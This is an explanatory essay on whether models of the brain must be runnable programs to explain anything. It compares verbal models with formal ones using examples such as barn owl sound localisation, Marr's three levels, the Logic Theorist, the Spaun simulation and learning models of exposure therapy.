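# Must a Model of the Brain Run to Explain? Executable Models, Verbal Models and Explanation in Neuroscience

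## The question and the ideas it rests on

Neuroscientists disagree about what a model must be like to explain what brains do. Some hold that a model of how the brain does something explains it only if somebody can build and run the model, usually as a computer program. By that standard, a description in words or a diagram of boxes and arrows does not explain, even when it fits every known fact. Their opponents think that words, diagrams and proofs can explain, and that many programs run without explaining anything.

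A barn owl can hunt a mouse in the dark by hearing alone. A textbook might explain in one paragraph how the owl works out how far left or right the mouse is, along these lines. Sound from the mouse reaches the nearer ear slightly before the farther one. Nerve fibres carry signals from both ears to a row of cells, with a built-in delay between the two signals that differs from cell to cell. A cell responds only when both signals arrive together, so which cell responds depends on where the mouse is, and the owl turns its head accordingly. Jeffress proposed this scheme in 1948, and Krakauer, Ghazanfar and colleagues report in *Neuroscience Needs Behavior* (2017) that later experiments on barn owls confirmed most of its predictions.

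A program could do the same job. Its input is two sound waves, one from each ear. It slides one wave along the other in tiny steps, finds the shift at which they match best, converts that shift into an angle, and turns a simulated head by that angle. The programmer has to specify details that the textbook author could leave out, starting with the distance between the ears. If that distance is d and sound travels at speed c, a source at an angle θ from straight ahead gives an arrival-time difference of roughly d sin θ / c. If d is 5 centimetres, a mouse 30 degrees to the right gives a difference of about 73 microseconds (millionths of a second), and a mouse directly to one side gives the maximum, about 146 microseconds.

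Suppose further that the sound is a pure tone of 5,000 cycles a second. The wave repeats every 200 microseconds, so a shift of 73 microseconds in one direction and a shift of 127 in the other match equally well. Both lie within the possible range, and the second corresponds to a mouse about 61 degrees to the left. The simulated head will turn one way or the other, perhaps depending only on which shift the program tries first. The textbook paragraph already had this problem, but few readers would have noticed it there.

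Unlike the paragraph, the program has definite consequences, which anyone can find without relying on the author's intuition. It also does something like the owl's job, taking in sound and producing a head movement. But a sceptic can fairly reply that the explanatory idea, delays plus coincidences, was already in the paragraph, and that the programmer got it from there.

The view that explanation requires running a model contains two claims that need separate tests. The first is a claim of necessity, that a model must run in order to explain. The psychologists Guest and Martin come close to stating it in *How computational modeling can force theory building in psychological science*. They write that scientific inference "must step through theory, specification, and implementation" before its results can have explanatory force for a theory. In *What is computational neuroscience?*, the neuroscientist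 Romain Brette describes the milder aim of understanding the brain's operations in enough detail that they "could potentially be simulated on a computer".

The other claim is that running is sufficient for a model to explain. Few people state it so directly, but it underlies the familiar idea that to build a thing is to understand it. A person can hold either claim without the other. A second owl program might contain only a long table of recorded sounds, each paired with the correct head angle, and return the angle for the closest recording. It runs, and if the table is long enough the head turns the right way, but someone who insists that explanations must run could still deny that this program explains anything about owls. Another person might accept that every working program explains something and add that some proofs, which don't run, also explain.

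People also mean different things by a model that "runs", from one that a programmer could code to one that acts on a world and handles the results.

### Models, simulations and mechanisms

*On the Role of Theory and Modeling in Neuroscience* (Levenstein, Alvarez and colleagues, 2023) defines a model as a structure together with an interpretation of how it relates to something in the world. The structure need not be mathematical. For example, a rat that has lost its dopamine cells to a toxin is a model when researchers take it to stand for a patient with Parkinson's disease.

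A verbal model describes, in ordinary language or an informal diagram, how a system works, but gives no rule for computing what the system will do. The textbook paragraph on the owl is an example. The theoretical neuroscientist Abbott (2008) calls such accounts "word models" and contrasts them with equations, which require a modeller to be precise, complete and consistent. A formal model is written in mathematics, logic or code, so its consequences follow by fixed rules. It is executable if it is complete enough for a machine to run it step by step and produce behaviour.

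Levenstein and colleagues give a very small formal model, for the voltage V across the membrane of a nerve cell that nothing is exciting:

τ dV/dt = −V + V_rest

Here V_rest is the voltage at which the cell settles, and τ (tau) is a time that sets how quickly it gets there. The voltage drifts back to rest, moving faster the farther away it is. To simulate the model is to run it step by step. Suppose the cell rests at −70 millivolts and starts at −50, and τ is 10 milliseconds. With one-millisecond steps, the voltage covers a tenth of the remaining distance each time, reaching −52 after one step, −53.8 after two and about −63.0 after ten. This equation also has an exact solution, V(t) = V_rest + (V₀ − V_rest)e^(−t/τ), where V₀ is the starting voltage. It gives about −62.6 after ten milliseconds. Such a small gap is typical because a program that divides continuous time into steps only approximates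 the solution to the original equation, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013) explains.

The exact formula is an analytic result, meaning that somebody derived it without running anything, and it covers every starting voltage and every τ at once. According to Gerstner, Sprekeler and Deco (2012), mathematical theory fully describes a model's behaviour at all settings, but only for fairly simple models, while simulation works on any model but samples only some of the settings. Fum (2007) argues for running models because people can follow a chain of verbal inference only so far, whereas a running model can include chance events and very many parameters and still show what the theory implies.

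The result of a simple formula can surprise even people who know it by heart. Guest and Martin use the example of a pizzeria that offers two 12-inch pizzas for the price of one 18-inch pizza. Nearly everyone learns the area of a circle at school, yet when a Twitter account pointed out that the 18-inch pizza is bigger than the other two together (254 square inches against 226), the replies were mostly surprise or disbelief. People knew the formula but compared the number of pizzas instead of calculating their areas. Guest and Martin conclude that writing a model down and running it are different steps, and that mistakes can go unnoticed between them. They acknowledge that the pizza calculation can be done with a pencil.

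The target phenomenon is whatever the model is supposed to explain, such as the owl's turn towards the mouse. "The brain" is too broad to be a target phenomenon. Thompson, in *Forms of explanation and understanding for neuroscience and artificial intelligence* (2021), suggests that talk of explaining the brain is shorthand for explaining all the phenomena the brain takes part in. A mechanism is a set of parts and activities organised so that together they are responsible for the phenomenon. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) adds that every mechanism is a mechanism of some phenomenon, and that the phenomenon determines what belongs to the mechanism. The mechanism of sound localisation, for example, includes the owl's ear-to-ear delays but not its digestion.

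### Marr's three levels

David Marr (1982), a British neuroscientist who worked on vision, argued that a machine that processes information needs explaining at three levels. His example was a supermarket cash register.

The computational level concerns what a machine computes and why. A cash register adds rather than multiplies because addition fits what everyone expects of a bill: buying nothing costs nothing, the order of the goods makes no difference, two piles cost the same separately as together, and a refund cancels a purchase. Marr notes that these conditions provably define addition. The algorithmic level concerns how the register represents numbers and what procedure it uses to transform them. It might use Arabic numerals and the schoolroom rule of adding the rightmost digits first and carrying. The hardware level concerns the physical thing that carries out the procedure. A child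 with a pencil and a machine full of transistors can follow the same algorithm. Marr's favourite unusual example was a computer that plays tic-tac-toe, which two builders made out of Tinkertoys, a children's construction set.

The owl fits the same scheme. The computational problem is to find a sound's direction from the waves reaching the two ears, the algorithm uses delays and coincidences, and the hardware is particular fibres and cells. Krakauer and colleagues point out that gerbils solve the same problem with a different algorithm and a different circuit. So a program built on Jeffress's idea could turn a simulated gerbil's head in the right direction and still give a wrong account of how gerbils locate sounds.

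In Marr's scheme, running becomes relevant at the algorithmic level. He wrote that for a process to "actually run", somebody has to choose a representation, and with it an algorithm. The computational-level theory does not run. It consists of conditions and a theorem about them, yet Marr counted it as the explanation of why the register adds. This seems to count against the necessity claim, but its defenders can reply that Marr thought a complete understanding needed all three levels, and two of the three concern things that run.

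Marr also criticized programs that ran without a theory behind them. He recalled that in the early years of computer vision, some researchers would try a new edge-finding trick on images and observe the result. He thought these studies were less useful than they could have been, because nobody had worked out precisely what the tricks were supposed to achieve. He had the same complaint about recording from nerve cells and hoping that an explanation would emerge. Krakauer and colleagues quote his comparison with trying to understand a bird's flight "by studying only feathers".

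### What, how and why

Levenstein and colleagues sort models by the kind of question scientists use them to answer. Their example is the place cell, whose firing depends on where the animal is. Place cells are found in the hippocampus, a region deep in the brain.

A descriptive model captures what the cell does, for example with an equation that gives its firing rate at each position in a room. A mechanistic model shows how the inputs that reach the cell, the connections around it and the processes inside it together produce the firing. A normative model addresses why the cell should behave like this at all. The modeller starts from a goal, here the animal's need to keep accurate track of its location, and works out what a system that served the goal well would do. In a quantitative model, the goal is expressed as an objective function, a formula that scores how well the system is doing.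 The approach assumes that something, usually evolution, has pushed the system towards a high score, but Levenstein and colleagues warn that evolution does not guarantee this.

"Explain" means different things across the three. Levenstein and colleagues call all of them explanations. Thompson follows a common usage in philosophy, in which a description, however accurate, is not an explanation. Some philosophers are stricter still, including Kaplan and Craver, whose 3M requirement ties a model's variables to parts of the mechanism. Part of the disagreement over running models is therefore about what "explain" means.

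Running contributes something different to each kind of model. Running the place-cell equation means reading a firing rate off a curve, and if the equation explains what the cell does, it does so without being run. The demand that a model run has most force for mechanistic models. Such a model is meant to show that certain parts, in a certain arrangement, give rise to a behaviour, and a simulation can show whether they do. The standard example is Hodgkin and Huxley's 1952 model of the nerve impulse, in which the impulse emerges from the interaction of four linked equations. But Levenstein and colleagues also count Donald Hebb's verbal proposal of 1949 as mechanistic. Hebb proposed that connections strengthen between cells that fire together, and used this to suggest how part of a pattern could bring back a whole memory. Finding the best solution in a normative model may take a computer or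 a proof, but either way the model explains the behaviour by showing that it serves the goal.

A model can also change kind while its equations stay the same. Hodgkin and Huxley offered part of their model as "an empirical description" of how the membrane's permeability changes over time, and neuroscientists now cite the whole as a mechanistic model of how impulses arise. If Levenstein and colleagues are right that the category depends on the question, nobody can tell from a program's code alone whether it provides an explanation.

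### Why working scientists care

In 2017, at the first conference on Cognitive Computational Neuroscience, the neuroscientist Jim DiCarlo asked a panel whether they were "even after the same thing". Their answers, which Thompson reports in *Towards a common theory of explanation for artificial and biological intelligence*, differed widely. Yann LeCun, a machine-learning researcher, wanted to replicate animal intelligence in artificial systems. For the neuroscientist Jackie Gottlieb, success meant characterising a system reproducibly at some level of abstraction. A working machine would therefore be LeCun's goal but at most a tool for Gottlieb.

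Differences like this affect how scientists judge results. In her 2021 article, Thompson describes researchers who train an artificial neural network to classify natural sounds and then find that its internal activity predicts recordings from the auditory brain better than the best hand-designed model. Someone who equates understanding with "being able to build" will call that progress, while a critic will say that the field now has two systems it does not understand instead of one. A journal referee who accepted the necessity claim could also send back a purely verbal theory and ask for code.

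Such judgments also affect funding. In an earlier version of their article, Levenstein, Alvarez and colleagues (2020) attributed the rapid growth of neuroscience partly to strong funding from the United States and the European Union, including the American BRAIN Initiative, and reported continuing confusion among researchers about what a theory is and how to evaluate one. A related dispute, over whether to study behaviour before circuits, has already reached funders. The Association for Psychological Science, in *If Neuroscience Needs Behavior, What Does Behavioral Science Need?*, described neuroscientists arguing over Krakauer and colleagues' article on Twitter and in journal clubs, and traced the same divide in the institutions and policies that govern federal money for psychological science. A funding panel that took a running simulation as proof of understanding would have good reason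 to pay for bigger simulations, while a panel that did not would first want to know which question the simulation would answer.

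## What "executable" can mean

People who call for "executable" models may be asking for any of four things. The weakest demand is that somebody could code the model, and the next is that somebody has coded and run it. A stricter demand is that the model perform the organism's task using the kind of input the organism gets. The strictest is that the model's actions change its next input.

### Programmable

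A model is programmable if a programmer could code it without adding anything that matters. Logicians have an exact standard for this, called an effective procedure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) gives four conditions for one. It has a finite number of exact instructions. Anyone who follows them correctly gets the result in a finite number of steps. A person could carry it out with only pencil and paper, and would need no insight or ingenuity. Alan Turing argued in 1936 that a very simple abstract machine can carry out any such procedure. If he was right, a computer can run any model that meets the four conditions as it stands.

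The textbook paragraph about the barn owl fails the test because it ends with the owl turning its head "accordingly". A programmer would have to decide how far the head turns and what happens when two cells respond at once. The programmer could easily make these decisions and get a working program, but it would then depend on details that the textbook doesn't provide.

The demand for executability applies to an account of the brain, not to the brain itself. In *The Causal Topography of Cognition*, the cognitive scientist Harnad (2012) points out that a computer can approximate just about any causal system, including "a galaxy, a gall-bladder or a grain of sand". So even if a brain could in principle be simulated, that is no evidence that a particular account of it can be programmed. Brette's aim of an account that "could potentially be simulated" requires only that the account be programmable.

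Some accounts can be programmed but would take far too long to run. Checking by truth table whether a logical formula is always true means listing every combination of true and false for its variables. Ten variables need 1,024 rows, but a hundred need about 10³⁰, which would take a computer that checks a billion rows a second about 40 trillion years. One conceivable psychological account of how people prove theorems is that they search through all the possibilities. *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving* (Newell, Shaw and Simon, 1958) specified a procedure of this kind and estimated that it would need hundreds or even thousands of years for theorems that the paper's own program proved in minutes.

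They also thought psychologists had been writing programs, or something close, before there were computers to run them. Their best example was Adriaan de Groot's analysis of how chess players choose a move.

### Implemented

A model is implemented once somebody has coded and run it. For Newell and his colleagues, the program was itself the theory. They wrote that an observed behaviour is explained by "a program of primitive information processes that generates this behavior". In their view, a program describes behaviour the way a differential equation describes an electrical circuit. They needed the computer only to find out what the program would do, and they denied that they were likening computers to brains.

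Their example was the Logic Theorist, a program that looks for proofs in elementary logic. They gave it the axioms of Whitehead and Russell's *Principia Mathematica* and then the first 52 theorems of the second chapter, one by one, and let it use whatever it had already proved. It proved 38 of them, about half in under a minute each. They then erased those theorems from its memory and gave it theorem 2.12 again, which had taken it about ten seconds the first time. This time it failed, but when they put back a single earlier theorem, it succeeded after fifteen minutes, in three steps instead of one.

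Newell and colleagues had written every instruction in the program, but they could have predicted such results in detail only by having someone carry out the instructions by hand. The results also resembled human performance, since people too find a theorem easier to prove when they have just proved another that helps.

Above all, the experiment was a test of sufficiency. If the program finds proofs, then its processes are enough to find proofs, and there is no need to credit a theorem-prover with some further mysterious power. Passing this test is not the same as explaining human thought, and the program's inventors didn't think it was. In *Human Problem Solving* (1971), Simon and Newell described the sufficiency proof as "only a first step". They compared it to a conjuring trick, where someone who can predict that a rabbit will come out of the hat still doesn't know how it got there. They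 wrote that a program explains human problem solving only to the extent that it finds solutions by the processes people use.

To find out what those processes were, Newell and Simon recorded students reasoning aloud while working on logic problems. Their next well-known program, the General Problem Solver, compares the current state of a problem with the goal, picks out a difference, and looks for an operation that would reduce it. They compared the students' transcripts with a printout of the program's steps, and where the two differed, the modeller had something specific to fix.

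They did claim one guarantee for programs. A program "containing magical instructions does not run", so a theory that runs cannot contain a little man in the head who does the difficult part. This is true, but it does not exclude the owl program, which looks up recorded sounds in a long table and has no magic in it either. Another objection is that much of a program's code is not theory. Newell and colleagues conceded that many details of the Logic Theorist probably had no counterpart in people.

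An implemented model need not perform any task that an animal performs. The Blue Brain Project built a detailed simulation of a piece of a young rat's somatosensory cortex, which handles touch, from data on the types, positions and connections of its cells. The philosopher Irvine, in *Simulation in computational neuroscience*, describes an experiment in which the team varied the calcium level and background excitation of the simulated tissue. The synchrony of its firing changed in a regular way, as it also did in slices of real tissue. This is evidence about how cortical tissue behaves, but the simulated tissue was not distinguishing textures or doing anything else that a rat uses its cortex for.

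### Task-performing

The demand that models do whole tasks goes back to Newell (1972). In *You Can't Play 20 Questions with Nature and Win*, he discussed a set of experiments that he admired but worried would never add up to a coherent account of the mind. He listed 59 phenomena that psychologists had discovered and 24 either-or questions they were using to make sense of them, such as whether the mind works serially or in parallel. He thought these questions never got settled. For example, people who hear different items in each ear at a rapid rate find it easier to report one ear's items and then the other's than to report them pair by pair. Eighteen years and some hundreds of papers after the first explanation of this, a new article in *Science* offered another.

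Newell argued that a person can do the same task by different methods, and that theories about one or two mechanisms don't specify which method is used. They lack what programmers call a control structure, the part of a program that determines which operation comes next. His main example was Atkinson and Shiffrin's 1968 model of human memory. It specified the memory stores, but its users had to devise a separate control scheme for every task. The flow diagrams in other papers had a similar gap, and he observed that they were "not sufficient to perform their tasks".

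He suggested three solutions. Psychologists could build complete models that carry out the experimental task. They could choose one complex activity, such as chess, and explain all of it. Or they could write a single program that performs the tasks in many small experiments, taking in the instructions for each as a human subject does.

In *Cognitive computational neuroscience*, Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2018) call for models that perform cognitive tasks using components that neurons could plausibly implement. This requirement excludes many models that already run. Some models of the connections between brain regions, for instance, can generate realistic brain activity but don't perform the task that the person in the scanner is performing.

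Kriegeskorte and Douglas also care about what information a model starts from. They use the term "oracle model" for one that relies on information the animal doesn't have. For example, a model might predict a visual area's response from the label "face", which a person has attached to the picture. The animal has to detect the face from the light reaching its eyes, and a model that starts from the image's pixels has to detect it too. The Logic Theorist performs a task but falls short of this standard, because it begins with symbols already in its memory, while a student has to read them off a page. Newell and colleagues acknowledged that their theory avoided most questions about the senses and movement.

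Deep neural networks, which pass an image through many layers of simple units, do start from pixels. The philosopher Rosa Cao and the neuroscientist Daniel Yamins use the term "runnable abstraction" for a simplified model that still performs the task on new inputs and predicts the system's behaviour. But a network can meet the demand for one target phenomenon and fail it for another. Many of these networks learned to recognise objects from huge numbers of photographs labelled with the right answer. Kriegeskorte and Douglas accept them as models of how the brain processes an image, but not of how it learned to, because infants get far fewer labelled examples.

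### Closed-loop

When a network classifies photographs, its answer does not affect which photograph it receives next. The output of the owl program that compares two sound waves does not affect its input either. The program does the owl's task from the owl's kind of input, but it stops after turning the simulated head once.

In a closed-loop model, the turn would change the sound at the ears, which would help with the pure tone that could have come from 30 degrees to the right or about 61 degrees to the left. Suppose the mouse is on the right and the tone continues. If the head turns right by 30 degrees, the two waves arrive together, and no other shift within the possible range matches. If it turns left by 61 degrees, the mouse is about 91 degrees to the right of the beak, and the best matches are at shifts of 146 and 54 microseconds in opposite directions. Neither shift is zero, so a program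 that compares the waves again after the turn can detect the error. The single-turn program would need some other way to resolve the ambiguity.

Irvine reports that the neuroscientist Haim Sompolinsky similarly criticizes standard network models for treating perception as passive when animals actively seek out information. Brette goes further and argues that a model of perception has to include the loop between the animal and its world.

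Reinforcement-learning models have a loop of this kind. The simulated agent acts, observes the new state of its environment, may receive a reward, and adjusts its later choices. Kriegeskorte and Douglas note that these models often assume the perceptual work has already been done. An agent in a maze may be given the number of its square, whereas a rat would have to recognise the place. Such a model closes the loop without meeting the demand about input, so the grades form a ladder only if each one includes the requirements of those below it.

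### Solving, fitting and being

Several other uses of models are easy to confuse with running them. One is using an exact solution, such as the formula for the voltage of a resting nerve cell. A computer may do the arithmetic, but it isn't stepping through anything the cell goes through. Nobody had such a formula for the Logic Theorist.

Fitting a curve means adjusting the numbers in a formula until its output matches the data. A computer usually does this, but the steps it takes are for finding good numbers and don't represent steps in the brain. Kriegeskorte and Douglas class most such formulas as "data-analysis models", which they do not count as models of how the brain processes information.

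A model that steps through a process can also contain fitted numbers, and with enough of them a good match to the data is weak evidence. Newell admired Donald Dansereau's 1969 thesis, on how people multiply numbers such as 17 and 638 in their heads, because Dansereau measured each of his simulation's adjustable quantities in a separate small experiment instead of choosing values to fit the data. There were half a dozen or more of these quantities, including the time it takes to move a number into memory.

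Running a model of something also differs from producing the thing itself. Harnad's example is a simulated furnace, which may follow the workings of a real one in every relevant respect but cannot heat a real house. Likewise, a simulated heart does not pump blood as an artificial heart does. The philosopher John Searle (1980) had already made this point in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*. *From Maps to Metabolism* (Bishop and Nasuto, 2026) quotes his remark that nobody expects a simulated fire to burn down the neighbourhood, or a simulated rainstorm to "leave us all drenched".

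Searle argued against what he called strong AI, the view that a computer with the right program really is a mind. He had no objection to weak AI, which treats the computer as a powerful tool for stating and testing hypotheses about the mind.

Defenders of strong AI can answer that some things do survive simulation. McGrath and Russin (2024), in *Multiple Realizability and the Rise of Deep Learning*, use the example of chess, which people can play on a board, with coconuts in the sand or on a computer. All three are chess, because a pawn is defined by where it starts and how it may move. The philosopher David Chalmers, whom Harnad is answering, grants that a simulated stomach digests nothing but holds that a mind depends only on the pattern of causal interactions among its parts. The dispute is therefore about whether thinking is more like heating or chess. It continues today, and Bishop and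 Nasuto side with Searle, as does Alexander Lerchner in a 2026 paper they discuss. Closing the loop would not settle it, because Searle thought that a robot's camera would only give the program more symbols.

A model can explain a mind without having one. Similarly, a computer simulation of the solar system may explain the planets' orbits even though nothing inside the computer orbits anything. Harnad denies that running a program is enough for a mind, but he accepts that a computational model can give a full causal explanation of what it models without being an instance of it. It is also possible to produce a mind without being able to explain it, as parents do.

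Harnad allows that a robot able to do everything a person can do, for a lifetime, would explain how such abilities are possible. But he adds that the model would have to resemble the brain to explain how the brain produces them.

If, as Searle argues, running a program is never enough to produce intentionality, the capacity of thoughts to be about things, then brains cannot produce it merely by running the right program. A simulation of nerve cells could still help explain how brains produce it.

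### One model on all four grades

Spaun, a simulated brain that Chris Eliasmith and colleagues published in 2012, receives images through a simulated eye and responds by moving a simulated arm. Irvine counts eight tasks that it can do. In one, it sees a list of digits and then writes it from memory. In the table, the target phenomenon is memory for such a list. Spaun would do worse if the target were the growth of memory during childhood, since Irvine notes that it cannot be used to study how a brain develops.

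| Grade | Does Spaun meet it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Programmable | Yes | Its equations and connections are complete enough to code |
| Implemented | Yes | Eliasmith's team coded it and ran it |
| Task-performing | Yes | It starts from images of the digits and ends with arm movements that write them |
| Closed-loop | No | Its eye and attention are fixed, so what it writes does not change what it sees next |

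## The case against verbal models, and their defence

A verbal model fails even the weakest demand for executability, because nobody can code it without adding something. In *Theoretical Neuroscience Rising*, Abbott (2008) thought that such models are often flawed as well as incomplete. The closing sections of older neuroscience papers contain word models that sound reasonable, Abbott wrote, but "turn out to be inconsistent and unworkable" once somebody writes them as mathematics.

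Critics of verbal models make four objections, any of which can apply to a theory without the others. The wording can hide a contradiction. It can leave out assumptions on which the predictions depend. Two readers can draw different predictions from the same sentence. And people are bad at working out in their heads what a complicated system will do.

### Hidden contradictions

Abbott gave no examples of inconsistent word models. Eric Thomson asked for some in a blog post also titled *Theoretical neuroscience rising*. He also doubted that mathematics forces anyone to be consistent, since a person can write down both a > 0 and a < 0.

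In *Why are Formal Models Useful in Psychology?* (1990), the psychologist Douglas Hintzman describes an unworkable theory of his own. As a graduate student, he wrote a term paper that explained visual illusions by the way cells in the visual cortex respond to patterns of light. His instructor was as excited about the theory as he was, until the instructor tried to make it work in algebra and couldn't. Hintzman couldn't make it work either, though he had already received an A for the paper.

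Hintzman's example of an outright contradiction is a claim in a 1985 textbook on learning that men have more sexual partners than women do. The context showed that the claim was about partners of the opposite sex. Hintzman challenged anyone to build a formal model in which the claim is true and there are as many women as men. Each new couple adds one partner to the men's total and one to the women's, so the two averages have to be equal.

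Defenders of the textbook's sentence can say that it refers to the typical man and the typical woman. Suppose there are ten of each, and every man has had two partners. One woman has been with all ten men, another with two, and the remaining eight with one each. Both averages are two, but most of the women have had fewer partners than any of the men. So the sentence is impossible as a claim about averages but could be true as a claim about typical people. It is similarly hard to show that a verbal theory contradicts itself, because its defenders can usually find a consistent reading, and critics would say that this is what is wrong with it.

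Scientists asked to rank six virtues of a theory put internal consistency first, ahead of agreement with the evidence, according to *Lessons for Theory from Scientific Domains Where Evidence is Sparse or Indirect* (Woensdregt, Fusaroli and colleagues, 2024). Thomson accepted that people usually find contradictions in equations quickly, especially when they try to simulate the equations.

Other kinds of nonsense survive the translation into mathematics. Thomson had written that nonsense is harder to hide in differential equations than in prose. Rob Clewley, who builds mathematical models for neuroscience, replied that it is surprisingly easy to hide there, and Thomson agreed. A detailed model of a nerve cell can have 100 adjustable numbers. Modellers had no agreed way of setting some of them, such as the density of ion channels along the cell's branches, which leaves a careless modeller plenty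 of room to get the desired result.

A program can run even if it contains a contradiction. If one line of code sets a cell's resting voltage to −70 millivolts and a later line sets it to −65, most programming languages will use the later value and give no error message. Stephan Lewandowsky, a psychologist who has argued for computational modelling for decades, warned in *The Rewards and Hazards of Computer Simulations* (1993) that code can depart from the theory it is meant to express without the modeller noticing.

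### Missing assumptions

According to a well-known theory of short-term memory, people hold words in a "phonological loop", where memory traces fade within a few seconds unless people silently repeat the words. Ecker and Lewandowsky (2012) object in *Computational Constraints in Cognitive Theories of Forgetting* that the theory fits almost any result, because it can explain forgetting by too little repetition and remembering by enough repetition.

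To predict how much people will forget, a modeller has to decide how fast the traces fade, whether they fade steadily or quickly at first and then slowly, and how much each repetition restores. Lewandowsky and Simon Farrell counted at least 144 computer models that such decisions could produce from the verbal theory, with a wide range of predictions. The number is large because the choices multiply, so that even seven yes-or-no decisions give 128 models.

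Klaus Oberauer and Lewandowsky tested two models in which memories fade, one of them a version of the phonological loop, on experiments in which people had to remember items while doing a distracting task. Both models consistently underestimated how much distraction harmed memory and overestimated how much delay did. A rival model called SOB, in which items partly overwrite one another and memories do not fade with time, did well. This is good evidence against the two models, but a defender of the phonological loop could reply that there are another 143 versions to test.

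Neuroscientists have a similar problem with consolidation, the process that supposedly protects new memories from being lost. On one account, the hippocampus keeps reactivating a recent memory until the cortex can store it without the hippocampus. Ecker and Lewandowsky note that estimates of how long this takes range from minutes to decades, which again lets the theory fit nearly any result.

When modellers built networks that consolidate memories in this way, they found that the process needed conditions the verbal account had left out. The network had to learn slowly and mix practice on different memories, because otherwise new learning wiped out what it already held. The modellers also had to control how the network selected memories to strengthen. If it always selected the memory that was already strongest in the simulated cortex, that memory became stronger still, was selected again,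 and crowded out the rest. The modellers called this "runaway consolidation", and one way to prevent it was to let the simulated hippocampus influence the selection. These conditions are all compatible with the verbal theory, and the need for slow learning explains why consolidation is slow, which the theory had only described.

Brown (2014), in *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, makes the same charge against box-and-arrow diagrams, using an example from the biologist Yuri Lazebnik. If biologists studied radios by removing one part from each of a hundred radios and noting what went wrong, they might end up with a diagram in which the antenna feeds the circuit board and the circuit board feeds the speaker. The diagram is correct, but nobody could build a radio from it. An engineer would trace the components and draw the circuit, and Brown says the engineer has then understood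 the radio. A circuit diagram doesn't run either, so Brown is asking for an account complete enough to build from, which is the demand that a model be programmable.

The defenders' best reply is that filling the gaps means making choices for which the theory gives no reason. Benthem de Grave, Hasselman and Bijleveld (2022), in *From work stress to disease*, turned a leading verbal theory of stress into equations. The theory is that the body's response to stress causes lasting damage if it happens too often, goes on too long or adapts badly. Their equation for the stress hormone cortisol is

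dC/dt = −ρC + κ ΣI(t − τ)

Here C is the concentration of cortisol in the blood and ρ is the rate at which the body removes it. ΣI(t − τ) is the number of nerve impulses driving the hormone system half an hour earlier (τ is the delay), and κ is the cortisol each impulse adds. To build the model, Benthem de Grave and colleagues kept only the first of the theory's three routes to damage. They used cortisol to represent the body's whole response, treated each impulse as either on or off, and adjusted several numbers by eye until the simulated cortisol curves resembled published ones.

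With further equations that link cortisol to disease, the model can make predictions that the verbal theory cannot, such as whether it is healthier to take Saturday and Sunday off or Wednesday and Sunday. But if a prediction were wrong, it would be hard to know whether the error lay in the theory or in one of the modelling choices.

Hintzman uses simple arithmetic to show how a simplifying assumption can make a good theory look wrong. Suppose people recall half the words on a list at each attempt, and a modeller wants to predict what share they will recall at least once in two independent attempts. The textbook calculation is 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.25, or 75%. But if half the words are so easy that people always recall them, and the other half so hard that they never do, the right answer is 50%. The textbook calculation assumes that every word is equally easy for every person. No psychologist believes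 this, but a modeller who forgets that the calculation assumes it might reject a theory whose main ideas are correct.

Guest and Martin see the number of choices as a strength, because anyone who dislikes one can replace it and run the model again. This is a fair answer when a model has only a few such choices. With 144 versions, someone has to run many of them to learn which choices matter.

### Predictions that depend on the reader

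Guest and Martin describe a bodybuilding forum where somebody asked whether it was safe to do a full-body workout every other day. Almost all of the 128 replies were about whether "every other day" means three and a half days a week or four, even though everyone understood the words and knew how many days a week has.

Scientific terms can be much looser than that. *Surrogates for Theory*, published by the Association for Psychological Science, criticizes one-word explanations and compares them to inkblots, in which people can see whatever they like. Its example is "availability", which in some areas has replaced a century of separate, quantitative work on recall, recognition, recency and frequency. Hintzman quotes another psychologist, Michael Watkins, who observes that critics of a theory of memory are nearly always said to have misunderstood it, and the theory survives unchanged.

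Guest and Martin's remedy is to work from ideas to data in a fixed order. A researcher starts with a framework, a general set of concepts such as working memory, and within it states a theory, which makes causal claims about particular phenomena. The researcher then writes a specification, which describes the theory exactly enough for someone to code it and separates its real claims from incidental details. Running the code, called the implementation, suggests hypotheses, and experiments provide data to test them.

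The pizza example shows how the middle steps work. In words, the theory is that the better deal is the order with more food. The specification defines the amount of food in an order of N pizzas with radius R as φ = NπR², and says the customer should choose order i over order j if φᵢ is greater than φⱼ, and j otherwise. The implementation is a few lines of Python that test whether two 12-inch pizzas are more food than one 18-inch pizza and return "False".

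Guest and Martin changed the formula while coding it, so that it adds up the pizzas one at a time. The program can now handle an order of one 11-inch and one 13-inch pizza, which total about 228 square inches, still less than the 18-inch pizza. The verbal theory did not change. The specification also makes a choice nobody cares about, which is to pick order j when the two amounts are equal.

The order of the steps matters most when the data contradict the hypothesis. The researcher then has to go back up the steps and find out what was wrong with the code, the specification or the theory, rather than write a new hypothesis that fits the data.

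Guest and Martin insist on implementation, but they allow a specification to be written in ordinary sentences if it is exact, and they don't ask every study to include an explicit model. Their own example, which compares one 18-inch pizza with two 12-inch pizzas, also shows that running a program and explaining its result can be different things. The program's output, "False", is enough to choose between the orders. The explanation is that area grows with the square of the width, so the single pizza is larger (18² = 324, against 2 × 12² = 288). This explanation fits in one sentence and also applies to pizzas of other sizes.

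Exposure therapy provides a more serious case of a theory with two readings. A person with a phobia repeatedly meets the feared thing in safe conditions, and a natural description is that the person learns the thing is safe. *Using computational models of learning to advance cognitive behavioral therapy* (Berwian, Hitchock and colleagues, 2025) sets out two formal models of this learning, which differ on whether the fear is likely to return.

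In the simpler one, the person attaches a value V to the feared situation and corrects it after each encounter:

V_new = V_old + α(R − V_old)

R is how good or bad the outcome really was, and α is a learning rate between 0 and 1. Suppose V starts at −1, nothing bad happens (so R is 0), and α is 0.2. V rises to −0.8 after one encounter, −0.64 after two and about −0.11 after ten, by which point the old expectation has nearly gone.

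In the other model, the person can decide that the safe encounters belong to a new kind of situation with its own value. Fear then falls quickly because nothing bad has ever happened in the new situation. But the old value is still −1, so the fear returns if the person later judges that the old situation is back. A therapist trying to prevent relapse would want to know which of the two is happening, but "the person learns that it is safe" could describe either.

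Psychologists had drawn this distinction in words, however, well before Berwian and colleagues. Some thought that exposure changes the original fear memory, and others thought that it creates a competing memory of safety. Berwian and colleagues describe their models as formal versions of such theories rather than alternatives to them. The mathematics also specifies when each kind of learning should happen and how fast, and it adds numbers such as α that researchers can estimate for each patient. A careful writer could have removed the ambiguity in this case without mathematics, but would have needed it to supply the numbers.

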